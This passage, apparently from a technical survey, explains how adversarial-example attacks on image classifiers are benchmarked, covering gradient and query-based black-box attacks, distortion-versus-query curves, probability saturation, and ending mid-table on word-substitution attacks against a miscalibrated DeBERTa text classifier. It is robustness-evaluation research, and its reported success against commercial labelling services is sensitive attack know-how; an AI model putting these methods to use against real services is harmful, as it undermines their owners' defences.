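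They also checked how a class's logit changes along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example. On 1,000 handwritten digits and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the change was mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. This supports treating the slope as roughly constant along that line, although a correlation of 0.9 still allows some curvature.

Newer methods remove the outer search for c. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) introduced the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), which adjusts ε during a single run. As *HO-FMN* (2024) describes it, the attack starts with no limit on the perturbation. Each iteration moves the image towards a wrong class, then tightens the limit if the image is already misclassified. An iteration uses one forward and one backward pass, so 1,000 iterations take 2,000 passes, or 0.5% of Carlini and Wagner's original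 budget. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), uses two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration. Its restarts begin at half the best example's distance from the original image, which concentrates the search where an improvement could lie.

### Fixed ε and minimum distortion

A fixed-ε search tests whether an attack can fool the classifier with a perturbation no larger than ε. Across a set of images, the share that the classifier still gets right is its robust accuracy. The search tries to make the error as large as possible, so it may go far beyond the boundary, and the size of its perturbation is a poor estimate of D. The number of steps before the first success is not a reliable measure of D either, because it also depends on the step size.

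A minimum-norm search gives a distance for each image. An evaluator can use these distances to calculate robust accuracy at every ε, because an image counts as broken wherever ε is at least its distance. To get distances from a fixed-ε method, the evaluator has to run it repeatedly with different values of ε, which divides the budget between the runs.

The choice can change the ranking of classifiers. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers at ten L2 limits using AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four attacks. Seventeen moved by at least five places as the limit changed. A classifier that looks stronger than another at one limit may therefore have images closer to the boundary.

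### How AttackBench scores a method

By 2024 there were dozens of gradient attacks, and most papers had compared them under different budgets. For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet classifiers, mostly defended ones. They allowed each attack 2,000 passes per image and kept the least distorted adversarial example it found, even if the attack would have returned a later, more distorted one. For attacks with a fixed distortion limit ε, they split the 2,000 passes across ten values of ε, doubling or halving it until they had bracketed the smallest value that worked, then narrowing the interval.

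The true D is unknown, so the benchmark uses the smallest distortion that any of the attacks found for each image. The score compares areas under the curve of robust accuracy against ε:

score = (a × ε₀ − area for the method) / (a × ε₀ − area for the best distortions)

Here a is the accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the smallest limit at which the best distortions break every image. Both areas stop at ε₀. A score of 100% means the method matched the best distortion on every image, and 0% means it broke no images within ε₀.

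Suppose a classifier gets four images right, the best distortions are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a method finds 1, 2, 4 and 6. Then ε₀ is 4. When every image starts out correctly classified, the area is the average distortion, with anything above ε₀ counted as ε₀. The area is 2.5 for the best distortions and 2.75 for the method, so the score is (4 − 2.75) / (4 − 2.5), or 83%. Adding a fifth image that the method and the best attack both broke at 40 would raise the score to 98%, even though the method's results on the first four would be the same. A score of 98% therefore does not mean that the distortions are within 2% of the best.

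These are some of the results for L∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Passes per image | Images fooled at any ε | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient sign | 60 | 97.6% | 62.9% |
| DeepFool | 257 | 98.3% | 46.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1,961 | 86.2% | 62.5% |
| PDPGD | 1,984 | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 1,988 | 99.9% | 94.6% |
| APGD | 1,530 | 100% | 97.5% |

PDPGD is a minimum-norm method that adjusts the balance between distortion and misclassification as it runs. APGD, a version of PGD that sets its step sizes automatically, was one of the best methods here, although it was designed for a fixed ε. The one-step method takes 60 passes because it also searches for ε. The Carlini-Wagner score is for a version limited to 2,000 passes, so it does not show how well the attack would do with its original number of passes.

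No attack scored 100% across the classifiers for any norm. Nearly all the leading methods normalise the gradient so that its length does not determine the step size. None of the top-ranked methods uses a fixed step size.

The choice of software affected the results as much as the choice of method. For L1 perturbations on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, but the version in one popular library scored about 26%. That version used five random starts by default instead of one, and ran out of passes before trying smaller limits. For L2 perturbations on ImageNet, the original code scored 36.2%, while another library's version, which measured the classifier's error differently, scored 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors. A large distortion from a single implementation is therefore weak evidence that an image is far from the boundary.

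### Dividing one budget among several methods

If different attacks do best on different images, running several and keeping the smallest distortion should bring the estimate closer to D. Scionis and colleagues looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of passes among them. Their pool contains seven newer minimum-norm methods, including FMN, PDPGD and their own adaptation of APGD, and leaves out the older gradient sign method, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner search. The APGD adaptation starts from a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, then tightens the distortion limit after a success and loosens it after a failure.

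Each method could also target each of the nine most probable wrong classes, and five of the seven could use five random restarts. The targeted runs searched for a class with a nearer boundary, and they still counted if they ended in a wrong class other than the target.

They first recorded how each run's smallest distortion fell as it used up to 1,000 passes. A greedy algorithm then built the combination:

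1. Start with no passes assigned to any run.
2. Consider every permitted increase in a run's allocation, in units of 100 passes.
3. Make the increase that adds most to the average AttackBench score per extra pass.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out or no increase helps.

The allocations were chosen on 17 defended classifiers and tested on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each classifier and norm. For L2 perturbations, a budget of 4,000 passes was divided among three methods, one of them run with two measures of error. First runs took 2,300 passes and random restarts took the other 1,700. With a budget of 12,000 passes, first runs took 3,300, restarts took 4,000, and runs aimed at specific target classes took 4,700. Most of the extra budget therefore went to new starting points and new target classes rather than longer runs.

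Tripling the budget improved the average score on the 13 test classifiers only slightly:

| Norm | 4,000 passes | 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.83% | 98.94% |
| L2 | 98.83% | 99.56% |
| L∞ | 99.29% | 99.57% |

With 12,000 passes, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack's score on all 13 classifiers for L1, 12 for L2 and 10 for L∞. AutoAttack works at one distortion limit (ε) at a time, so Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct its curve from about ten limits. At the standard limits, where no reconstruction is needed, the combination was the stronger attack for L2, leaving robust accuracy an average of 1.5 percentage points lower than AutoAttack did. For L∞, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points. AutoAttack used between 192 and 7,006 passes across these two norms, so on weak classifiers it needed far fewer than any of the combinations.

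If a new classifier's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an older classifier's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can stop, because more passes can only lower the new classifier's curve further.

The combinations are a better starting point for estimating D than any single method. But the scores are relative to the same pool of attacks, and an attack outside the pool might find smaller distortions, particularly on classifiers that hide their gradients. All 30 classifiers were defended models, so the best division of passes could differ for an undefended classifier.

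### The distortion cost of a confident wrong answer

All these estimates of D stop counting at the boundary, where the wrong class barely leads. Carlini and Wagner's κ sets how far the wrong class's logit must lead. On a linear two-class model, the search then has to close the original gap and open a new one of size κ:

distortion = (gap + κ) / slope = D + κ / slope

An image classified with 99% confidence has a logit gap of 4.6. If the gap shrinks by 9 per unit of distortion, the image reaches the decision boundary at a distortion of 0.51. Setting the margin κ to 4.6 makes the classifier 99% confident in the wrong answer and doubles the distortion to 1.02.

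Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *DNNShield*, ran the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack on two ImageNet classifiers at low and high values of κ. These are their averages for one of their two ways of choosing the target class, on the 0-to-1 pixel scale:

| Classifier | κ | L2 distortion | Largest change to any value |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 10 | 1.69 | 0.07 |
| VGG16 | 70 | 7.43 | 0.24 |
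| ResNet50 | 30 | 1.63 | 0.06 |
| ResNet50 | 140 | 9.22 | 0.20 |

The average confidence in the wrong class was 100.0% in all four cases, even though the distortion grew more than fourfold. On ResNet50, the distortion per unit of κ also increased. Closing the original gap and adding the first 30 units required a distortion of 1.63, or at most 0.054 per unit, while the next 110 units required 0.069 each. The slope evidently flattens as the image moves deeper into the wrong class, so the linear formula would underestimate the distortion needed for a large κ.

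An attacker may accept the extra noise because confident errors transfer better to other models. Carlini and Wagner trained two digit classifiers on separate halves of the data and attacked one of them. The share of adversarial examples that also fooled the other classifier rose steadily with κ and approached 100% when κ was about 20. An attacker who builds the perturbation on a substitute model can therefore raise κ to make fewer queries to the target, but the noise will be more visible. An evaluator who wants to estimate D should set κ to zero.

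## Measuring cost and distortion through queries

An attacker who can't see a model's internals has to use queries to estimate which way to change the image. More queries make the estimate more accurate, so tests of query-based attacks directly show the tradeoff between the number of queries and distortion.

### Choosing the next candidate from scores

ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), an early score-based attack, estimates the gradient by finite differences. It raises one pixel value slightly and queries the model, then lowers the same value and queries again. Dividing the change in score by the change in pixel value gives one entry of the gradient. A 299-by-299 colour image has 268,203 pixel values, so a complete gradient takes 536,406 queries, and ten gradient steps take over five million. ZOO saves queries by updating a small random batch of values at a time, but each pair of queries still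 measures the effect of only one value.

NES (natural evolution strategies) changes all the values at once:

1. Draw a random noise pattern. Query the image with a little of this pattern added, then with the same amount subtracted.
2. Multiply the pattern by the difference between the two scores, so that patterns with a larger effect count for more.
3. Average the results over a batch of patterns, take a small step in that direction, and move any value that has changed by more than ε back to the limit.

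With 50 patterns per batch, each step takes 100 queries, and 100 steps take 10,000. Each estimate is poor. On a linear model, k random directions recover roughly √(k/n) of the gradient's length, which is 1.4% for 50 directions in an image of this size. But the errors of different batches partly cancel, so 100 steps together do about as well as one estimate from 5,000 directions. The perturbation is then 7.3 times as long as D. A complete finite-difference gradient would reduce it to D but take 54 times as many queries.

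A factor of 7.3 matters little when D is small. Carlini and Wagner's gradient search found an average untargeted distortion of 0.32 on images of this size. Multiplied by 7.3, that is 2.3, or about one grey level per value. This is why an attacker can fool an undefended network with thousands of queries rather than millions.

SimBA, which searches one direction at a time, uses each query result immediately instead of collecting a batch. At about 1.5 queries per direction, 10,000 queries cover about 6,700 directions, and the linear formula gives a distortion of 8.0 times D, close to the figure for NES. SimBA's practical advantage is that its perturbation starts at zero and the search can stop as soon as a query changes the class.

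Square Attack changes a square patch of neighbouring pixels in each candidate. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) describes how the attack draws random patches, using smaller ones as the search goes on, and keeps a change if the score moves towards an error. Under an L∞ limit, the attack moves the values inside the square to the edge of the permitted range. Each candidate takes one query. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) report in *Square Attack* that the method needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier attack in untargeted L∞ tests on ImageNet.

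Every candidate image in Square Attack has close to the maximum noise that ε allows, so a tester has to repeat the attack at several values of ε to see how the number of queries changes with the noise, as with fixed-ε gradient attacks.

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 29 query-based attacks, measured how often the score-based ones succeeded at different noise limits (ε). At ε = 1/255, Square Attack succeeded on 31% of images, and no other attack did better. At ε = 32/255, every attack reached 100% except NES, which reached 79%.

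They also plotted success against the number of queries for untargeted L∞ attacks on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. Among the random searches, Square Attack's success rose fastest. The four fastest attacks overall used directions from a substitute model, and their query counts don't include the work done on that model.

### Low-frequency noise

These searches need more queries as the number of values they have to explore grows. Restricting them to low-frequency noise, which varies slowly across the image, reduces that number because neighbouring pixels change together. A colour grid of 56 by 56 has 9,408 values, compared with 268,203 in the full image.

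The saving depends on how much of the gradient such patterns can express. Suppose that a fraction a of the gradient's length lies in a smaller space of m dimensions. On a linear model, k random directions from that space allow a perturbation of length

D × √(m/k) / a

instead of D × √(n/k). The smaller space helps whenever a is greater than √(m/n), which is 0.19 for these two sizes. If a is 0.5, the same number of queries produces a perturbation 2.7 times smaller, or the same perturbation takes about a seventh of the queries. The disadvantage appears late in the search. Once it has used all m directions, the distortion is still D/a, or twice D, and only finer noise can reduce it further.

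*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a saving of this order. In its test, a label-only attack on Inception-v4, an ImageNet classifier, sampled random directions first from the full image space and then from a space of 3 × 56 × 56 dimensions. The smaller space reduced the average distortion by a factor of 1.9 after 2,000 queries and by about 2.4 after 4,000 to 10,000. But when the attack also used gradients from substitute models, which already supplied better directions than random sampling could, the smaller space increased the distortion at 2,000 queries, from 9.9 to 20.5 with two substitutes.

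*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured which frequencies affect classifiers most by adding noise to one frequency band at a time in 1,000 ImageNet images. On a convolutional network, a transformer and an adversarially trained network, low-frequency noise raised the classification loss most, and the effect weakened unevenly towards high frequencies. The clean images also varied mostly at low frequencies. A searcher can therefore shape random noise to match the image's own frequencies without querying the classifier.

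On ResNet-50, Gaussian noise had to reach an average L∞ size of 0.363, or 93 grey levels, before the class changed. Noise shaped to the image's frequencies had to reach only 0.078, or 20 grey levels, which gives a much less distorted starting point.

Liu and colleagues found that the sign of the largest 2% of gradient entries changed at almost every pixel in convolutional networks and about every two pixels in transformers. Low-frequency noise is too smooth to follow these changes everywhere, so it has to rely on the combined effect of whole neighbourhoods of pixels.

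The appearance of adversarial noise depends on how the attack builds it. Independent changes to each pixel look like film grain, while low-frequency changes form soft blotches or waves of colour. Square Attack leaves coloured squares, and methods that build the noise in blocks can leave visible block edges. Two such perturbations may have the same L2 norm, so a curve of distortion against queries does not show this difference in appearance.

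### Searching with labels alone

A label-only search starts from a misclassified image, and the choice of image depends on the goal. For an untargeted search, the tester can mix more and more random noise into the original until its class changes. A targeted search usually starts from an image of the target class.

The Boundary Attack of 2018 takes a random walk along the decision boundary. At each step, it generates a candidate by changing the current image at random and moving it slightly closer to the original. If the model still misclassifies the candidate, the walk continues from there. Otherwise the attack discards the candidate and draws another.

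Discarding candidates wastes information, because each one shows which side of the boundary a nearby point lies on. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use these answers to estimate which way the boundary faces. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Run a binary search along the straight line between the current image and the original, stopping just on the wrong-class side of the boundary.
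2. Add many tiny random perturbations to this boundary image and query each result. Average the perturbations, counting those that gave a wrong class as positive and the others as negative. The average points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the wrong-class region.
3. Move the image in that direction, and halve the step until the class is wrong. The next binary search then starts from deeper inside the wrong class and can reach a boundary point closer to the original.

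Because step 1 stops slightly past the boundary, more than half of the perturbations in step 2 may give a wrong class. Chen and colleagues subtract the average answer to reduce the resulting error. They use 100√t perturbations in iteration t. For a 224 by 224 image, their precision setting implies about 26 queries for each binary search. Excluding the trial steps, 1,000 queries are enough for about five iterations, 5,000 for 16 and 20,000 for 42.

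Other label-only methods use the boundary's geometry differently. SurFree searches along perpendicular directions, so it needs no gradient estimate. GeoDA assumes that the boundary is nearly flat around the image, which lets it estimate the boundary's orientation with fewer queries.

Ray search describes a perturbation by its direction and length. For any direction, a binary search finds the length at which the class changes, and the attack looks for the direction with the shortest length. OPT, an early version, uses finite differences to estimate how this length changes with direction, so it needs a binary search for every comparison. Sign-OPT uses one query to check only whether a new direction is better or worse. It tests the new direction at the old length, and if the image is misclassified there, the boundary in that direction must be closer.

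Saving queries this way makes the gradient estimate less accurate. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that with q perpendicular random directions in an image of n values, the cosine between Sign-OPT's estimate and the true gradient averages about √(2q/πn). For 200 directions, this is 0.20 on a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.02 on a 299 by 299 image.

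### What each halving of the distortion costs

Chen and colleagues compared three label-only attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, using 100 correctly classified images. These are the median L2 distortions for the untargeted goal:

| Method | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| OPT | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

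HopSkipJump's perturbation, if spread evenly over the image, would shrink from 6.4 grey levels per value to about half a grey level. Between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, its distortion falls by a factor of 4.2, or 2.1 halvings, so each halving takes about 2.2 times as many queries. Between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, each halving takes 2.6 times as many.

Straight-line interpolation between the published points on logarithmic axes puts the distortion at 4.9 after about 2,200 queries, 2.4 after 4,700 and 1.2 after 12,000. The three halvings took roughly 1,200, 2,500 and 7,300 extra queries. If each halving had quadrupled the total, as the linear calculation for SimBA predicts, they would have taken 3,000, 12,000 and 48,000.

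The difference is probably due to where each search starts. The fourfold rule describes a search that begins at the original image and adds only as much noise as necessary. HopSkipJump begins with far too much noise, and its first few iterations can remove the excess with few queries.

Later halvings of the distortion require larger multiples of the query budget. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, HopSkipJump's median distortion fell from 0.56 to 0.21 to 0.13 at the same three budgets, and the multiplier rose from 3.1 to 7.4, well past four. On handwritten digits, quadrupling the budget from 5,000 queries reduced the distortion only from 1.67 to 1.48. No search can reduce the distortion below D, so the multiplier must eventually grow without limit. Extending a curve from its first few thousand queries will therefore underestimate how many queries the last reductions in noise require.

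An early flat stretch in a curve is weak evidence that the search has come close to D. The Boundary Attack's distortion hardly changed between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, then fell almost twelvefold by 20,000.

Targeted searches leave much more distortion than untargeted ones after the same number of queries. After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median distortion was 10.95 for targeted attacks, 13 times the median for untargeted attacks. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the stricter goal and partly to the arbitrary starting image, which can lead the search to a poor local minimum.

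### Label-only curves from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods start from better directions or make better use of each query. Prior-OPT, by Ma and colleagues, takes candidate directions from the gradients of substitute models. It measures each one accurately with binary searches and combines the random directions into a single estimate that takes fewer queries. In theory, for a CIFAR-10 image, a substitute's direction improves on a random one even if its cosine similarity with the true gradient is only about 0.014.

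They attacked a vision transformer on 1,000 ImageNet images. The average L2 distortions for the untargeted goal were:

| Method | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 37.8 | 19.4 | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| Sign-OPT | 51.1 | 25.3 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| Prior-OPT, two substitutes | 26.5 | 11.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

The factor by which queries must grow to halve HopSkipJump's distortion again rises, from 2.1 at the start to 2.8 between 5,000 and 10,000 queries. For Prior-OPT, it rises from 1.8 to 4.7. Prior-OPT reaches low distortion sooner, so it also sooner reaches the part of the curve where each further halving requires a much larger increase in queries.

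Prior-OPT's advantage did not extend to targeted attacks on the same model. After 20,000 queries, its distortion was 12.7, compared with 8.9 for HopSkipJump and 8.3 for Sign-OPT. A direction that leads to the target class in one model may lead to a different class in another, which makes a substitute model less useful.

Xu and colleagues added momentum to ray search. Their ARS-OPT combines the current direction with the trend of earlier updates, estimates the gradient at this look-ahead direction, and then corrects its course. PARS-OPT adds substitute models. For an idealised version on a smooth, convex problem, they prove that the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T iterations, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. Their average untargeted L2 distortions on Inception-v4 were:

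| Method | 2,000 queries | 4,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.5 | 26.3 | 11.7 |
| SurFree | 38.5 | 26.4 | 13.8 |
| GeoDA | 20.1 | 14.3 | 9.7 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.2 | 23.3 | 8.8 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.6 | 24.2 | 9.3 |
| ARS-OPT, 9,408 dimensions | 25.0 | 10.4 | 3.9 |
| PARS-OPT, two substitutes | 9.9 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

Momentum alone made little difference in the untargeted attacks, where Sign-OPT was slightly ahead at 10,000 queries. Most of the improvement came from the smaller search space and the substitute models. PARS-OPT needed 2,000 queries to reach a distortion of about 10, or five grey levels per value, while ARS-OPT needed about 4,000 in the smaller space and more than 9,000 in the full one. Momentum helped more in targeted attacks on the same model, with a distortion of 12.7 after 20,000 queries compared with 16.3 for Sign-OPT.

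Some of these curves cross. GeoDA performs much better than Sign-OPT at 2,000 queries but worse at 10,000. Any comparison of two attacks' efficiency must therefore specify a distortion or a query budget.

Under an L∞ limit, RayS simplifies ray search by moving every pixel value by the same amount, up or down, and searching only over the signs. It starts with all values moving up, then tries flipping the signs in each half of the image, then in quarters, eighths and smaller blocks. It keeps a flip if the boundary gets closer. ADBA tests two flips at the current distance and compares them more closely only if both still produce a wrong class.

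Liu and colleagues built on these methods with DPAttack, which starts from the frequency-shaped noise and flips whole runs of equal sign instead of fixed blocks. For noise built in 8 by 8 blocks, this leaves about 11,000 units to search instead of 150,000 values. They report the percentage of 200 ImageNet images on which each untargeted attack succeeded within ε = 0.05, or about 13 grey levels, on ResNet-50:

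| Method | 50 queries | 100 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0 | 15.0 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 21.0 |
| RayS | 16.5 | 25.0 | 70.5 | 89.5 | 100 |
| ADBA | 22.5 | 49.5 | 87.5 | 93.5 | 100 |
| DPAttack | 55.0 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 97.5 | 100 |

DPAttack found adversarial examples for more than half the images with 50 queries, although it had access only to output labels. On four commercial image-labelling services with the same ε, it succeeded on 75% to 100% of images, with an average of about 20 queries. An adversarially trained ImageNet model was much harder to fool, and the attack succeeded on 48.5% of images with 1,000 queries.

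The HopSkipJump row is hard to reconcile with earlier results. Chen and colleagues reported a median L∞ distortion of 0.017 for HopSkipJump after 5,000 queries, also on an ImageNet ResNet-50. At least half of their images were therefore within 0.05, compared with 21% in the newer test. Different settings or software probably explain part of the gap, so the table is better evidence of how many queries DPAttack needs than of its lead over HopSkipJump.

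*BlackboxBench* also finds RayS efficient in untargeted L∞ attacks on ResNet-50. Distortion fell rapidly at first with RayS, while Sign-OPT and OPT still had large errors after many queries. But Sign-OPT did well in both L2 comparisons above, so the best method for one norm may be a poor choice for another. The benchmark's fastest label-only attack, CISA, uses a substitute model.

For targeted attacks, just finding a direction that reaches the target class can take many queries. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested directions on ImageNet made from the signs of the difference between the original image and a second image. These directions reached the target class about once in ten attempts when the second image came from that class, and about once in 190 when it came from another class. Their attack therefore varies a target-class image by rotating it, cropping it, adding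 noise or changing its colours. It tests each direction with one query and starts a ray search from the first that works.

With one image of the target class and ε = 0.2, the attack succeeded on 17.1% of ImageNet images after 500 queries, 24.6% after 1,000 and 40.2% after 5,000. The best of the five other attacks reached 35.5% after 5,000, and RayS, which starts without a target image, never succeeded. Giving the attack 30 images of the target class raised its success rate after 5,000 queries to 77.4%. An ε of 0.2 allows pixel values to change by up to 51 grey levels, so the successful images may be very noisy.

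### Mean, median and success rate

Most papers calculate the mean and median number of queries over successful searches only, so an attack that succeeds only on the easiest images can appear to need few queries. In the test by Liu and colleagues, a version of the Bounce attack with a limit of 100 queries needed an average of 23, compared with 31 for DPAttack. But Bounce succeeded on 16% of images and DPAttack on 66%. If every failed search used its full 100 queries, the average per image, including failures, was 88 for Bounce and 54 for DPAttack.

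The same effect can hide an improvement. On CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues report a median of 1,302 queries for targeted RayS and 1,299.5 for their own attack, with means within 3% of each other. Within 5,000 queries, however, RayS succeeded on 38.9% of images and their attack on 81.0%. Their attack could break many images that RayS could not, and including those images kept its average query count up.

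The mean and median number of queries can differ widely even when nearly every search succeeds. In another test by Liu and colleagues, on a large CLIP model (which matches images with text), DPAttack succeeded on all 200 images with a limit of 40,000 queries, taking a median of 103 queries and a mean of 1,555. For an attacker who needs only one image to work, the median or a lower figure is the better guide. A tester who has to break the whole set will average 1,555 queries per image, mostly because of a few difficult images.

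Zheng and colleagues divide the average query count by the success rate to get a single score. At 100 queries, this gives 144 for Bounce and 47 for DPAttack, which corrects their order. However, an attack that averages 100 queries with 50% success gets the same score as one that averages 200 with 100% success, even though the first failed on half the images.

Average distortion has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues attacked a CLIP model with PARS-OPT and two substitutes, and counted a search as successful if its L2 distortion was below √(0.001n), or 12.3 for a 224 by 224 image. After 10,000 queries the average distortion was 8.4, but 21.2% of images were still above the threshold. A few searches that stall near their starting image can also raise the mean far above the median. Comparing HopSkipJump's median of 9.75 after 1,000 queries on a ResNet with its mean of 37.8 on a vision transformer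 therefore doesn't show how much harder the transformer is to attack.

A more informative measure is the share of all attacked images broken within a stated ε after each number of queries. It counts failures and gives a median for the whole set. ADBA's median over its successes was 59 queries with a limit of 100, but it broke only 49.5% of images, so its median over all images was above 100. DPAttack's median over all images was below 50. Small differences in this share can be due to chance. With 200 images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and in one case Bounce's success rate fell from 17.5% to 16% when its limit rose from 80 queries to 100.

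## Ruling out search cost that does not reflect distance

A search can use thousands of queries, or fail altogether, on an image that is close to the decision boundary. This happens when the classifier's outputs contain too little information to guide the search. Suppose two networks classify the same image, one with a logit gap of 4.5 and a slope of 9, the other with a gap of 20 and a slope of 40. The boundary distance D is 0.5 in both cases. The first network reports a confidence of 98.9%, which falls visibly as the image changes. The second reports 100.0% until the image is about 60% of the way to the boundary, so until then a searcher who sees only that figure cannot tell which changes bring the image closer.

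### Saturated probabilities

With two classes, a small fall in the logit gap lowers the confidence p by about p(1 − p) times that fall. This factor shrinks quickly as confidence rises:

| Confidence | Logit gap | p(1 − p) | Fall in confidence when the gap falls by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 0.0094 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

If a service rounds its probabilities to four decimals, the change in the last row disappears. The gap would have to fall by about 0.4 before the reported confidence dropped from 0.9999 to 0.9998. Rounding hides the most at the highest confidences, so it can make confidently classified images look harder to attack even if they are no further from the boundary than other images.

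The runner-up's probability is more informative. In the same two-class example, it rises from 0.000100 to 0.000111 when the gap falls by 0.1. A searcher who receives both probabilities unrounded can calculate the gap by taking the logarithm of their ratio. The number of queries a score-based search needs therefore depends on how many classes the service returns probabilities for, and to how many significant figures.

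Computers also round internally. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, explain that 32-bit arithmetic can represent numbers as small as about 10⁻³⁸, but loses anything below about 10⁻⁷ when adding it to 1. The standard softmax performs such an addition, so once the gap exceeds about 16.6, the computer stores the confidence as exactly 1. The cut-off is 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic and only 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, where every confidence above about 99.6% becomes 100%. These cut-offs are for two classes and can be somewhat higher with more.

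### Why logit differences keep the signal

Gradient access does not automatically solve the problem. PGD usually tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. With two classes, the gradient of this loss is 1 − p times as long as the gradient of the gap, so at a confidence of 0.9999 it is ten thousand times shorter. The shorter length alone does not affect an attack that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. But when the computer rounds p to 1, the predicted class's contribution to the gradient becomes zero, while the contributions of the other classes remain nonzero until the gap reaches about 88. The attack then raises the rival logits without accounting for its effect on the predicted class's logit. At larger gaps the whole gradient is zero, so the attack cannot take a step.

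Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this on a defended CIFAR-10 classifier. They ran 100 steps of PGD with an L∞ limit of 0.031, about 8/255. Almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant of up to 1,000 made the attack much more successful, although the division changes neither D nor any image's predicted class.

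In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) divide each image's logits by that image's current gap and multiply them by a constant t before computing the loss. With two classes, their formula makes the useful part of the gradient proportional to t / (1 + eᵗ), which is largest at about t = 1.28. An earlier version of the method used t = 1, which makes the useful part only 3% smaller, so in this case nearly all the benefit comes from dividing by the gap.

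Another solution is a loss that never computes probabilities. Carlini and Wagner's search uses the difference between two logits, whose gradient does not shrink as confidence rises. They used it to test defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015. The defender trains a network whose softmax divides the logits by a high temperature, then trains a second network on the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. The second network learns large logits to compensate for the division. When the defender removes the division for normal use, those logits saturate the softmax. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on 100% of images, with or without distillation.

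Another defence from that period failed for a similar reason. *Comment on "Biologically Inspired Protection of Deep Networks from Adversarial Attacks"* (Brendel and Bethge, 2017) traces the apparent robustness of highly saturated networks to numerical limits that made the gradient computation unstable. For networks with a saturated softmax, scaling down the final layer's outputs was enough to make the attack work.

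A difference between logits still grows or shrinks when the defender rescales them, so extreme scaling could in principle hide its gradient too. For AutoAttack, Croce and Hein therefore designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which for a correctly classified image is

DLR = −(highest logit − second highest) / (highest logit − third highest)

In the earlier example with logits of 6, 2 and 1 for cat, fox and dog, the DLR is −4/5. Doubling every logit leaves the DLR unchanged but lowers the cross-entropy loss from 0.025 to 0.0004. The ratio requires at least three classes, so it cannot be used to test a two-class model.

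Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 classifiers trained to resist L∞ perturbations. With their automatic version of PGD, average robust accuracy was 54.0% for cross-entropy, 49.5% for the plain logit difference and 48.5% for DLR. Cross-entropy therefore overstated robustness by at least five percentage points on average. On individual classifiers, robust accuracy with the logit difference was up to 21 points higher than with DLR, and never more than 5 points lower. Under an L2 limit, the choice of loss made little difference, so saturation does not affect every test.

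### Correcting the temperature of text classifiers

The cleanest experiment on this problem comes from text classification. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), Raina, Tan and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative. They made an overconfident copy by dividing its logits by a temperature far below 1. This raised average confidence from 97.08% to 99.98%, but the two models gave the same label to every possible review, so any difference in their resistance to attack had to come from the search.

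They attacked the models with four methods that replace words or alter characters and use the model's output to choose the changes. They also tested DDi, a form of adversarial training that had accidentally produced almost the same overconfidence. To correct the temperature, they chose the value that best fitted the true labels of a separate set of reviews. They searched for adversarial examples on the corrected copy, then tested them on the original model. The table gives the percentage of reviews that the original model still classified correctly under three of the attacks:

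| Model | Temperature during the search | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unchanged | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Overconfident copy | Unchanged | 54.4 | 59.3 | 65.6 |
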